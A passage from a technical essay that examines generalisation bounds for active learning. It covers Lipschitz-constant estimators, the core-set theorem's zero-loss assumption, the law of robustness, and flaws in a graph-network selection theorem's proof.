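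Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimate how much this misalignment reduces the Lipschitz constant. If each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random, each set of ReLUs in a wide network reduces the constant by a factor of about π. With five weight layers, the product of spectral norms would then be about 100 times too large. Their algorithm, SeqLip, accounts for the misalignment by splitting the product into pairs of consecutive layers and finding the ReLU slopes that stretch inputs most for each pair.

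To compare such limits with the true Lipschitz constant, they trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer on 15,000 points from a smooth random function. With only two inputs, a search over a fine grid can find this constant, the network's steepest slope, almost exactly.

| Layers | Frobenius product | Spectral product | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
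| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

As depth increases from 4 to 10 layers, the steepest slope less than triples, while the spectral product grows almost 600-fold. At 10 layers, the spectral product is more than 1,000 times too large and SeqLip is 144 times too large. For AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, the spectral product was 36 million and SeqLip gave about 5 million. AlexNet's true constant remained unknown because a grid search over whole images is infeasible.

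Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, studied larger networks and used the training data to compute a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. At each training input they calculated the spectral norm of the network's Jacobian, which is the network's steepest slope in any direction at that point, and took the largest value. For ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the norm product exceeded this bound by about 40 orders of magnitude. Before training, the product was already on the order of 10²⁷.

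Part of that gap might come from steep regions between the training inputs, which the lower limit misses, but the evidence suggests that this part is small. In a two-dimensional problem with three classes, the largest slope was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 across a dense sample of a million points, while the norm product was 389.1. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, the slopes at mixtures of the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes were less than twice as large as at the images themselves. Sampling can't rule out a steeper spot somewhere, but a factor of 2 is negligible compared with a gap of 40 orders of magnitude.

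Both numbers also rise during training. For a fully connected network of width 256, the largest measured slope grew 63-fold and the norm product 66-fold. The bound applies to the trained network, so a constant calculated before training can't be used in it.

### Tighter estimators and their cost

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is infeasible for all but tiny networks. A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs where the same ReLUs are active, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest stretching factor in any region. A network with 180 ReLUs has up to 2¹⁸⁰ patterns of active ReLUs. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with two weight layers.

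The best-known compromise is LipSDP, introduced by Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). It uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU between any two inputs lies between 0 and 1. For the function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), the product of spectral norms gives a bound of 5.1. Since neither ReLU's slope can be negative, the two terms cannot reinforce each other, and the constant is at most 3. (It is actually 1, because both ReLUs switch on at x = 0.) LipSDP writes the slope limits as quadratic inequalities, one for each neuron, and combines them with adjustable non-negative weights into a single matrix condition. It then searches for the smallest t that satisfies this condition, and √t is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). The search is a semidefinite program,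 a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably but slowly.

Fazlyab and colleagues offer three variants. LipSDP-Layer has one adjustable weight per layer, LipSDP-Neuron has one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network also has one for each pair of neurons. LipSDP-Network is wrong, although it appears to be the most accurate. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample in which a small network that approximates a cosine has a Lipschitz constant of about 1, but LipSDP-Network accepts an arbitrarily small value as an upper bound. The other two variants remain valid, and later work such as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) omits the weights for pairs of neurons for this reason.

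The claim that LipSDP nearly matches the true constants of networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, also has a problem. Fazlyab and colleagues compare their results with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the constant, but this is not a valid lower bound for ReLU networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that computes y = ReLU(1000x) and then ReLU(−1000y). The product of its weights has norm one million, but its output is always zero, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. This problem does not affect the finding that LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller upper bounds than its competitors on the MNIST networks.

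Computation time rises steeply with width. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000. Deep networks can be split into blocks, and the computation then took about 12 minutes for a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each. However, multiplying the blocks' constants reintroduces some of the looseness in the bound that the method is meant to remove.

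Newer methods need less computation and still give a guaranteed bound. ECLipsE replaces the large program with a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so its running time grows in proportion to depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth. It also describes EP-LipSDP, which turns the program into an eigenvalue problem and keeps the optimal LipSDP value. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods of this family as much less scalable than norm products.

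Some of the slack in a norm product is cheap to remove. Dividing a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its output weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it can change the norm product a great deal. Kuang and colleagues searched for the rescaling that makes the product smallest. For a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, they obtained:

| Method | Upper limit | Time |
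|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 26.78 | not given |
| Product after the best rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling thus achieves more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

None of these methods uses the biases, which limits how accurate they can be. The function ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x) is zero everywhere if b = 0, but has slope 1 on an interval if b = 1. A method that ignores b must return at least 1 in both cases. Kuang and colleagues show that the resulting error can grow in proportion to the width of each layer, and so exponentially with depth.

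Even 17.88 is too large for a useful distance bound. The softmax halves it, to λ = 8.94. With L = 1 and class probabilities that do not change, the bound is informative only if the covering radius is below 0.11. By comparison, changing one pixel from black to white moves an image by a distance of 1 if pixels run from 0 to 1.

### Local constants

A global constant covers every possible input, including pure noise, but the core-set theorem only compares each pool point with its nearest labelled point. The line segment between the two stays inside a ball of radius r around the labelled point, so a constant that holds within each of these m balls is enough.

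Such a local constant can be far smaller than the global one. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the loss started at 0.02, and the global constant of 1 gave an upper limit of 0.12 at a distance of 0.1. The slope never exceeds 0.115 within that distance, so using 0.115 as the constant lowers the limit to 0.031. The true loss there is 0.030.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) calculates a guaranteed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant within a ball around a chosen input. The algorithm evaluates the network at the centre and bounds how far each neuron's input can move from its value there, which narrows the range of possible slopes. A tanh neuron can have any slope up to 1, but if its input stays between 2 and 3, its slope is at most about 0.07. A ReLU whose input stays negative always outputs zero, and one whose input stays positive is linear. The algorithm uses these narrower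 ranges to calculate the bounds for the next layer, and its running time is proportional to depth. Unlike the global methods, it uses the biases, because they help determine each neuron's value at the centre. As the ball shrinks, the result approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is the smallest value it could have.

Using that Jacobian norm directly, without the ball, gives no guarantee, and for the loss it is particularly misleading at labelled points. The better the network fits these points, the flatter the loss is there, however steep it is a short distance away. In the one-dimensional example, the slope at a training point with a loss of 0.001 is only 0.004, a 250th of the maximum. Evaluating the slope at all n pool inputs, which takes no labels, is a better check, but it still gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For all 1.2 million ImageNet training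 images, it also takes almost as much computation as training the network once, according to Khromov and Singh. For vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another, they report only slopes at data points, because the standard design has no finite global constant.

A guaranteed local constant applies only inside its ball, so a new input farther than r from every labelled point has no guarantee. The constant is also unknown until training ends, whereas the covering radius is known before any point is labelled. Minimising r alone may therefore not minimise the bound, because a labelled set with a smaller radius may produce a network with a larger local constant.

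The size of the balls is the main obstacle when labels are scarce. With only 20 labelled points, the balls must be large enough to cover the whole pool. In a large ball, most ReLUs are active for some inputs and inactive for others, so their slopes again range from 0 to 1 and the local Lipschitz bound approaches the global one.

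## The assumption of zero training loss

The core-set theorem assumes zero loss on the observed labels, but its proof also requires the average loss at a labelled point, taken over all its possible labels, to be zero. Equilbey calls this average the conditional risk. A network can have zero training loss and still have a large conditional risk, because it has fitted only the observed label.

Equilbey gives an extreme example in which fair coin flips decide all the labels in the pool and the learner sees just one of them. The learner chooses between a classifier that always answers heads and one that always answers tails. It takes the one that matches the label it saw, so the training loss is zero. Neither the loss nor the class probabilities depend on the input, so λ = μ = 0, even for the 0–1 loss. For a pool of 10,000 points at 95% confidence, the theorem's bound is just the confidence term,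 0.012, yet the classifier is wrong on about half the pool. The proof fails at the single labelled point, where the label that did not come up has probability 1/2 and a loss of 1, so the conditional risk is 1/2 despite the zero training loss.

Milder noise causes a smaller error of the same kind. Suppose one of two labels has probability 0.9 at a labelled point, and the network gives the observed label a probability of almost 1. With the loss 1 − p, the conditional risk is about 0.1 if the more likely label was observed and 0.9 if the other was, which averages to 0.18. This equals the nearest-neighbour rule's asymptotic error rate, 2q(1 − q) with q = 0.9. For this loss, no network's conditional risk can be lower than one minus the probability of the most likely label, so it can be zero only if the label is certain. Sener and Savarese's Euclidean loss also has zero conditional risk only if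 the label is certain, because a prediction with zero loss for one label has a loss of √2 for every other label.

### Why a softmax network never reaches zero

Even when the labels are certain, a softmax network with finite weights cannot have exactly zero loss, because the softmax gives every class some probability and the correct class always gets less than 1. If the correct class's score is g higher than those of nine other classes with equal scores, the loss 1 − p is 9/(9 + exp(g)). Reducing the loss to 0.01 requires a g of 6.8, and each further tenfold reduction requires another 2.3.

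Training therefore makes the weights grow without bound. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, describe the minimisers of cross-entropy as lying "off at infinity" for a broad class of networks that includes ReLU networks. The direction of the weights settles, while their size keeps growing slowly. According to *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t after training time t, so halving the loss requires about doubling the total training time.

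A computer may nevertheless report a loss of exactly zero. Ordinary 32-bit numbers carry 24 significant binary digits, so adding a term below 2⁻²⁴ to 1 leaves 1. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this rounding softmax collapse. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes it from underflow, where the exponential itself rounds to zero. A rival's term disappears at a lead of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) found that training became unstable or stalled at these leads. At a lead of 5.5 over a single rival, the true value of 1 − p is still 0.004.

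The theorem can be extended to training losses that are not exactly zero. If the loss ℓ is at most e at every labelled point, we can replace it with the larger of ℓ − e and zero. The new loss is zero at the labelled points and its Lipschitz constant is no larger, so the theorem applies to it if the labels are certain. The original loss exceeds the new one by at most e, so the bound on the pool loss rises by at most e. A small training loss weakens the bound mainly through the large Lipschitz constant needed to reach it.

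### Shrinking the weights

The remark by Sener and Savarese that shrinking the weight sum α leaves every predicted label unchanged is true of networks without biases. Multiplying all the weights in D layers by a positive factor t multiplies every score by t^D, which leaves their order unchanged. (With biases, those in layer k must change by t^k.)

But the softmax depends on the differences between scores, and these shrink too. As t approaches zero, every class probability approaches 1/C. The Euclidean loss then has one error of 1 − 1/C and C − 1 errors of 1/C, so it approaches

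√((1 − 1/C)² + (C − 1)/C²) = √(1 − 1/C)

For ten classes this is 0.95. The following values are for a three-layer network whose correct score initially leads nine equal rivals by 12:

| Weights multiplied by | α³ multiplied by | Lead of the correct class | Euclidean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 0.00006 |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 6.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.95 |

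The first reduction barely raises the loss, because this network's lead was larger than a low loss requires. After that the loss rises steeply. The lead and the Lipschitz limit always shrink by the same factor, so rescaling can't improve the ratio between them. With very small weights the loss is about 0.95 at every input, labelled or not. The gap between pool loss and training loss is then close to zero, as the theorem's distance term would suggest, but the network's class probabilities no longer reflect anything it has learned.

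### The slope needed to fit two classes

A lower limit on λ follows from the labels alone, whatever the architecture. Take two labelled points of classes a and b at distance Δ, each with Euclidean loss at most e. Keep the label a fixed and compare its loss at the two points. At the first point it is at most e. At the second, the softmax output lies within e of the target for b, which is √2 away from the target for a, so the loss for label a is at least √2 − e. The loss therefore changes by at least √2 − 2e over a distance of Δ, and

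λ ≥ (√2 − 2e) / Δ

With e = 0.05 and Δ = 0.5, λ is at least 2.6. For the loss 1 − p, the same argument gives a lower bound on λ of (1 − 2e)/Δ.

If the labels at both points are certain, the probability of class a also falls from 1 to 0 between them, so μ is at least 1/Δ. With both limits inserted, e = 0 and L = √2, the distance term in the core-set theorem is at least √2 (C + 1) r/Δ. The bound can be informative only if r is below Δ/(C + 1), which is Δ/11 for ten classes. Equilbey's first correction allows the factor C to be halved, which raises this threshold to Δ/6. When the labels are certain, Equilbey also removes the factor, in a bound that keeps the training loss as a term, and this raises the threshold to Δ/2.

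Fitting the labels less closely doesn't relax the condition r < Δ/2 in that last bound. If every labelled point has a loss of e, the minimum slope falls by 2e/Δ, but e is added to the bound. More labels may not help either. Suppose a dense pool fills a line, points are labelled at regular intervals of s, and the classes change somewhere between two of them. The nearest labelled points of different classes are s apart and the covering radius is s/2, so r = Δ/2 however small s becomes, and the bound stays vacuous even as the network's actual error shrinks towards zero.

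Equilbey found that, among 2,000 MNIST images, the closest two with different labels were 3.78 apart in pixel space. A network that fits both needs λ of at least 0.37, a modest slope. But the radius would have to be below 1.89, and even the closest two images of any kind were 1.45 apart.

The proof compares each pool point only with its nearest labelled point, so a network can avoid this limit by changing steeply in an empty gap between two classes, which does not raise the relevant λ. This version of λ can be measured after training by calculating the loss for every possible label at every pool input. The corresponding μ cannot be measured because it depends on the missing labels.

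### Noisy labels and the law of robustness

When labels are noisy, neighbouring points can have different labels even if the class probabilities hardly change. A network that fits them all must then follow the noise. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate the steepness this requires to the network's size. Their setting is regression with labels between −1 and 1. Let σ² be the noise level, the average variance of a label given its input, d the number of input dimensions, and P the number of weights. With high probability, every network in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

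(ε/σ) √(md/P)

apart from logarithmic factors. Fitting m points takes about m weights, but fitting them with a constant slope takes about md. The law has four main assumptions:

- The noise level is positive, since otherwise a smooth function might fit the labels perfectly.
- The weights are bounded by a polynomial in m and d, and the network's output is Lipschitz in them.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with Lipschitz constant K strays from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cK²)), for some constant c. A mixture of such distributions also qualifies.
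- The sample and the dimension are large enough.

For random labels of ±1, the proof idea starts from a fixed function with Lipschitz constant K. Isoperimetry prevents the function from being near +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near −1 on another, so one of these two sets of inputs has probability below about exp(−d/K²). The chance that the function fits m random labels is then at most about exp(−md/K²). Summing over N functions bounds the chance that any of them fits by about exp(ln N − md/K²). For a network with P bounded weights, a fine grid of weight settings makes ln N roughly proportional to P, so a fit is very unlikely if K² is much smaller than md/P.

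Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law is nearly tight. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost surely at least 1 apart, so a sum of smooth bumps, one per point, can fit any labels with a slope bounded by a constant, using m(d + 1) parameters. So noise alone does not force the function to be steep when points are far apart and the network is large. But unlabelled points in this geometry are also far from the labelled ones, so the covering radius is large.

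The law gives no usable bound when there are only a few labels. For one isoperimetric distribution and 95% confidence, it requires mε² ≥ 50,750, where ε is at most 1, so the sample size m must be at least 50,750. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, lowers this threshold to about 23,600 and states the remaining constants explicitly. For a network with 100,000 weights that exactly fits 60,000 Gaussian inputs with 784 dimensions and typical length 1, Peter's lower bound on the slope is at most 0.02. Two such inputs are about 1.41 apart, so fitting opposite labels of +1 and −1 already requires a slope of about 1.41. At this size, the two-point bound is about 70 times larger and needs only two labels. The law's contribution is to show how the required slope scales with size.

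Several later results change the law's assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution on a bounded space, but their limit is √(m/P), without the factor d. They conclude that about m weights may be enough for a smooth fit. They also prove a limit of order m^(1/d) for networks of any size, but m^(1/d) is only 1.01 for 60,000 points in 784 dimensions. Peter keeps the factor d for inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry permits, if the sample is large enough relative to the number of weights. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence*, extend the law to several outputs and to cross-entropy.

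The limit on the weights matters for three-layer networks. Bubeck and Sellke construct one with a single adjustable number that fits at least three quarters of a set of random labels with a slope of order d^(3/2), though that number may be as large as 2 to the power 2^d. For two-layer networks, *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020) conjectured that a smooth fit needs about one neuron per data point, whatever the size of the weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved this for ReLU networks, up to one logarithmic factor. Each ReLU bends the function along a hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes can't cancel, so a function with slope at most K can't contain a bend sharper than 2K, however large the original weights were. The proof does not cover smooth activations.

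A large network may still be very sensitive to small changes in its input. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) studied random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last of two layers. For common activation functions, the sensitivity of these models grew at least like m^(1/6), however many neurons they had. A second model, which approximates a two-layer network by its linear behaviour around the initial weights, reached the law's limit when its activation function was symmetric about zero.

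Noise also creates a gap between training loss and expected loss that no network with zero training loss can avoid. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, use the fact that the expected squared loss is never below σ². A network with a training loss of σ² − ε therefore has an expected loss at least ε higher, and one with zero training loss has a gap of at least σ². Bubeck and Sellke mention stopping training at the noise level as a way to escape their law. This also avoids the forced gap, but the training loss is then no longer zero.

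### Near-zero loss in practice

Sener and Savarese concede that zero training error is "not an entirely realistic assumption", but report that the resulting selection method works well. Their premise that networks fit their training points almost perfectly is widely shared. More and colleagues describe large networks as easy to train to nearly zero error. Das and colleagues largely agree, but note that this may be less true of large language models trained on web data of uneven quality.

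This is a good answer to the objection about exactness, since a small loss adds only a small term, but it doesn't address the coin flips, where zero training loss was no evidence of a low conditional risk. How much the coin-flip problem matters depends on the data. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. If such errors occur independently at random, a network that fits every label has an average conditional risk of about 0.06, which is tolerable in a bound. Treating the wrong labels as certain instead would remove this term, but a mislabelled image may lie very close to a correctly labelled one, and then Δ is tiny and both λ and μ are large.

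Low training loss also requires a steeper model, and Equilbey's measurements are consistent with this. Logistic regressions trained on 148 MNIST images, under eight different distances, had average losses on the labelled images between 0.01 and 0.76, with each image weighted by the number of pool points nearest to it. The model with the lowest loss had the largest distance term, 6.20, and the one with the highest loss had the smallest, 0.79. The input representations also differed, so training loss is not the only possible cause. Still, the model that came closest to the theorem's assumption of zero training loss had a distance term more than six times the largest possible loss.

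## The bound for graph networks and the assumed ReLU activation rate

The distance argument so far treats inputs, such as images, as separate points. In a citation network, the inputs are papers joined by links, and a classifier can use the words of the linked papers as well as a paper's own. *Active Learning for Graph Neural Networks via Node Feature Propagation* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) extends the core-set argument to this setting. Unlike the core-set theorem, its theorem assumes that each ReLU passes its input on with probability 1/2.

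### Graph convolution

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In node classification, each node has a list of numerical features and belongs to one of C classes. The learner receives the whole graph and all the features, but only m of the n labels, so the nodes are the pool.

A graph convolutional network, or GCN, mixes features along the edges before each ordinary network layer. One layer computes

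ReLU(S X Θ)

where X holds one row of features per node and Θ holds the layer's weights, which all nodes share. The n × n matrix S does the mixing. If node i has g_i neighbours, S gives it a weight of 1/(g_i + 1) on its own features and 1/√((g_i + 1)(g_j + 1)) on those of each neighbour j, which is roughly an average. After K layers, a node's output depends on the features of every node within K steps.

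Suppose a path has three nodes with one feature each, 2, 0 and −2. The left node has one neighbour, so its new value is 2/2 + 0 = 1. The middle node has two, so its new value is 2/√6 + 0 − 2/√6 = 0. One round of mixing gives 1, 0 and −1, and a second gives 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These are the path's propagated features, written SᴷX after K rounds, and computing them uses no weights or ReLUs.

Wu and colleagues' selection method, FeatProp, measures the distance between two nodes as the Euclidean distance between their propagated features. It then tries to find the m nodes that minimise the mean distance from a node to its nearest selected node, which is the k-medoids problem. The method uses neither a trained network nor labels, so it meets Equilbey's condition on selection rules.

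### The theorem and its assumptions

Wu and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The trained network has zero loss at the labelled nodes, and some unknown "true" GCN has zero loss on all the data. The proof takes the outputs of this true network to be the class probabilities.
- The loss has Lipschitz constant λ and lies between −L and L. Here λ refers to changes in the network's output, not in its input.
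- The absolute input weights of every neuron add up to at most α.
- Every ReLU is active with probability 1/2.

The labels must also be independent of one another once the graph and the features are given. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

pool loss ≤ (λ + L) αᴷ × (mean distance) + √(L ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For a two-layer network with λ = L = 1 and α = 2, the bound multiplies the mean distance by 8. On Cora, a citation network with 2,708 nodes, the second term is 0.024 at 95% confidence, so the bound is informative only if the mean distance is below about 0.12.

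Linked nodes are not independent draws, which rules out many standard tools. The Hoeffding step avoids this problem because it concerns only the labels. It still requires the labels to be independent, which is restrictive because two linked papers may share a subject for reasons that their recorded features do not capture.

A companion theorem replaces the mean distance with the largest distance, and Wu and colleagues compare the two bounds to argue for k-medoids over k-centre selection. The mean is never larger than the maximum, so the k-medoids bound is smaller. Most of that advantage comes from how the proof averages, because the mean-distance bound also holds for nodes chosen by k-centre.

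### What the activation rate does in the proof

The proof makes the same two replacements as the proof of the core-set theorem. Let i be an unlabelled node and j its nearest labelled node, at distance d. A layer-by-layer argument shows that replacing the loss at i with the loss at j introduces an error of at most λαᴷd. The second replacement, of the class probabilities, uses the activation rate.

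Sener and Savarese simply assume that each class probability has Lipschitz constant μ. Wu and colleagues try to derive such a constant from the true network. They treat each ReLU as a gate that multiplies its input by 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the input is. On average a gate halves its input, so the average output of the true network for class c at node i is

2⁻ᴷ × (SᴷX)_i Θ₁Θ₂ … Θ_K, taking column c of the last matrix.

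With the nonlinearities removed, the network is a linear map of the propagated features, scaled by 2⁻ᴷ, so the class probability changes by at most (α/2)ᴷd between the two nodes. Multiplying this by the largest loss L bounds how much the second swap can change the loss.

The final bound contains αᴷ rather than (α/2)ᴷ because Wu and colleagues round the second term up so they can add it to the first. The halving therefore has no effect on the result. They use the assumption to obtain linearity, which lets them express the change in class probabilities in terms of the distance between propagated features.

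That linearity leads to impossible probabilities. The middle node of the three-node path has a propagated feature of 0, so the linear map gives it a probability of 0 for every class, but the probabilities must add up to one. The two end nodes have features 0.5 and −0.5, so their probabilities for any class would have opposite signs. The GCN that Wu and colleagues define ends in a softmax, which would give valid probabilities, but their proof leaves it out. With the softmax included, averaging over the gates no longer gives a linear map.

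The constant α must also hold for the true network, whose weights nobody can inspect. The theorem therefore replaces one unknown, μ, with another and requires an extra assumption about ReLUs.

### Where the assumption comes from

Wu and colleagues call the activation rate a common assumption in the analysis of loss surfaces and cite three papers that use it. None of the three uses it to bound the loss on unlabelled data.

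The assumed ReLU activation rate goes back to Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), who wanted to explain in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* why training large networks rarely ends in a poor local minimum. They write a network's output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the weights along it if every ReLU on the path is active. They then assume that every path is active with the same probability ρ, independently of the inputs. Together with several other simplifications, this turns the loss into a function that physicists had studied as a model of disordered magnets. They warn of "a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions".

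Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, drops most of these simplifications but still assumes that every path is active with probability ρ and that its activity is independent of the inputs and the weights. Under these assumptions, averaging over the paths and dividing by ρ turns a ReLU network into a deep linear network, for which Kawaguchi proves that every local minimum of the squared loss is global. The paper calls the independence assumption unrealistic because it would make a path's activity unrelated to the input data.

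Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) extended the assumption to graphs in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*. They studied how strongly a node's output responds to the features of each other node. If all paths are active with the same probability ρ, the relative influence of node y on node x equals, on average, the probability that a K-step random walk from x ends at y. In heat maps of trained GCNs, the measured influence resembled the random walk. This gives the assumption some support, but only for relative influence, because ρ scales all influences equally and cancels when they are normalised. A bound on the loss depends on the actual size of the outputs.

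The later paper *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) states the assumption exactly. It replaces each ReLU(x) with x·z, where the z's are independent random gates that equal 1 with a fixed probability. The probability that a path is active is then the gate probability raised to the power of the number of layers, which for a rate of 1/2 gives Wu and colleagues' 2⁻ᴷ. The paper also states that paths are active independently, which is wrong because paths can share gates. At a rate of 1/2, two paths of two gates each that share one gate are both active with probability 1/8, not 1/16. This error does not affect the averages, which need only the probability that each path is active.

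### A ReLU compared with a random gate

An activation rate of 1/2 is often reasonable. If a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean zero, its ReLU is active with probability 1/2. The problem is that a ReLU is active exactly when its input is positive, whereas the gate does not depend on the input.

For a zero-mean Gaussian input with standard deviation σ, the average output of the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. The random gate passes positive and negative inputs equally often, so its average output is zero. Both have a mean square output of σ²/2, so a calculation that needs only the mean square would give the same result for either, but the proof relies on the mean.

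It also needs differences between nodes. Suppose the input to a neuron has mean zero at two nodes, with standard deviation 1 at one and 3 at the other. The average ReLU outputs are then 0.40 and 1.20, but the random gates in the proof would make both averages zero.

The assumed activation rate of 1/2 can also be wrong. If all features and weights are positive, every ReLU is always active. The output of a two-layer network with one neuron per layer and weights of 1 then changes by 1 when its input rises from 1 to 2, but the output of the proof's linear map changes by only 1/4. Rounding (α/2)ᴷ up to αᴷ happens to cover the error in this example. Using the measured rate instead of 1/2 would not solve the main problem, because a fixed rate cannot make a gate depend on its input.

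### Averaging does not pass through a ReLU

The other half of the proof, which concerns the trained network, treats the ReLU as an ordinary function that never enlarges the difference between two inputs. The ReLU does have this property, but the conclusion drawn from it is false.

A two-layer GCN mixes features between neighbouring nodes, applies weights and a ReLU, and mixes again. The proof removes the ReLU between the two rounds of mixing and bounds the change in output by a multiple of the distance between twice-propagated features. This step is invalid because the second round combines the ReLU outputs of several neighbours, and positive and negative values that would have cancelled without the ReLU no longer do so. The step would be valid if the ReLU acted separately on the two nodes being compared.

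The three-node path shows the failure. Compare it with a second path of the same shape whose features are all zero, and set all weights to 1:

| Middle node's value | Path with features 2, 0, −2 | Path with features 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed twice, no ReLU | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed, ReLU, mixed again | 0.41 | 0 |

On the first path, one round of mixing gives 1, 0 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, and the second round gives the middle node 1/√6, or 0.41. The distance between the two middle nodes' propagated features is zero, but their outputs differ, so the inequality fails however large the constant multiplying that distance is.

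The gap can affect a substantial part of a pool. If a pool contains many copies of both paths in equal numbers, the twice-propagated features have only three values, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so three labels are enough to reduce the mean distance to zero and the bound to its confidence term. If the label for the value 0 is on an all-zero path, the middle node of every path of the other kind is matched with a node at which the network gives a different output. These middle nodes make up a sixth of the pool, and a low loss at the labelled node implies nothing about the loss at them.

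The random-gate assumption would not justify this step, because independent gates at two nodes can differ even when the nodes have identical inputs, so the outputs would not obey a Lipschitz condition. The proof needs real ReLUs for the trained network and random gates for the true network.

### The sum over classes and the confidence term

The remaining faults are easier to repair. When the proof swaps class probabilities, it bounds the term for one class but omits the sum over all C classes. The correct term is CL(α/2)ᴷd, which is C/2ᴷ times the term Lαᴷd in the theorem. The theorem rounds (α/2)ᴷ up to αᴷ, so with two layers its term is large enough for up to four classes. Cora has seven, so this part of the bound should be 1.75 times as large. For CoraFull, a larger citation network with 70 classes, the factor is 17.5. PubMed has three classes and needs no correction.

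If the loss is never negative, we can halve these factors by using Equilbey's observation that the class probabilities must sum to 1. The factor for Cora becomes 0.875, so the theorem's constant is large enough after all. For CoraFull the factor falls only to 8.75, so the constant is still too small.

The confidence term is also too small. A loss between −L and L has a range of 2L, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

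2L √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

while the theorem has L inside the square root and no factor of 2. At L = 1 the correct term is twice as large, 0.047 instead of 0.024 for Cora. For larger L the ratio grows, because the correct term is proportional to L and the theorem's term only to √L.

Two errors come from the core-set paper. The first is using the weight sum α with Euclidean distances, and the second is inferring from zero training loss that the average loss over all possible labels is also zero. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Partition-Based Active Learning for Graph Neural Networks*, also object to the second, pointing out that both papers implicitly assume that each labelled point has only one possible label.

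### The experiments

Wu and colleagues tested FeatProp on four networks with 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 labels. They trained a two-layer GCN with 16 hidden neurons and repeated each run with five random seeds. Their main measure is Macro-F1. The F1 score of a class combines the share of its members that the network finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right, and Macro-F1 averages this score over the classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The following results are averages over the five label budgets, in per cent:

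| Network | Classes | Random selection | Greedy k-centre | FeatProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 74.9 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| PubMed | 3 | 71.7 | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| CoraFull | 70 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 14.9 |

FeatProp did best on all four, but only the gain on Cora is large. On Citeseer and PubMed, it beat random selection by 2.2 and 1.5 points, less than random selection's standard deviations of 4.0 and 4.5.

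The k-centre column does not isolate the effect of k-medoids, because the k-centre method also measured distances between a trained network's hidden activations rather than between propagated features. A separate experiment kept the propagated features and changed only the clustering step. K-centre selection again had lower accuracy, as the comparison of the two bounds would suggest. However, solving the k-centre problem more exactly did not help. On Cora, an integer-programming version took 12,260 seconds instead of 44 and scored 55.9 instead of 60.0.

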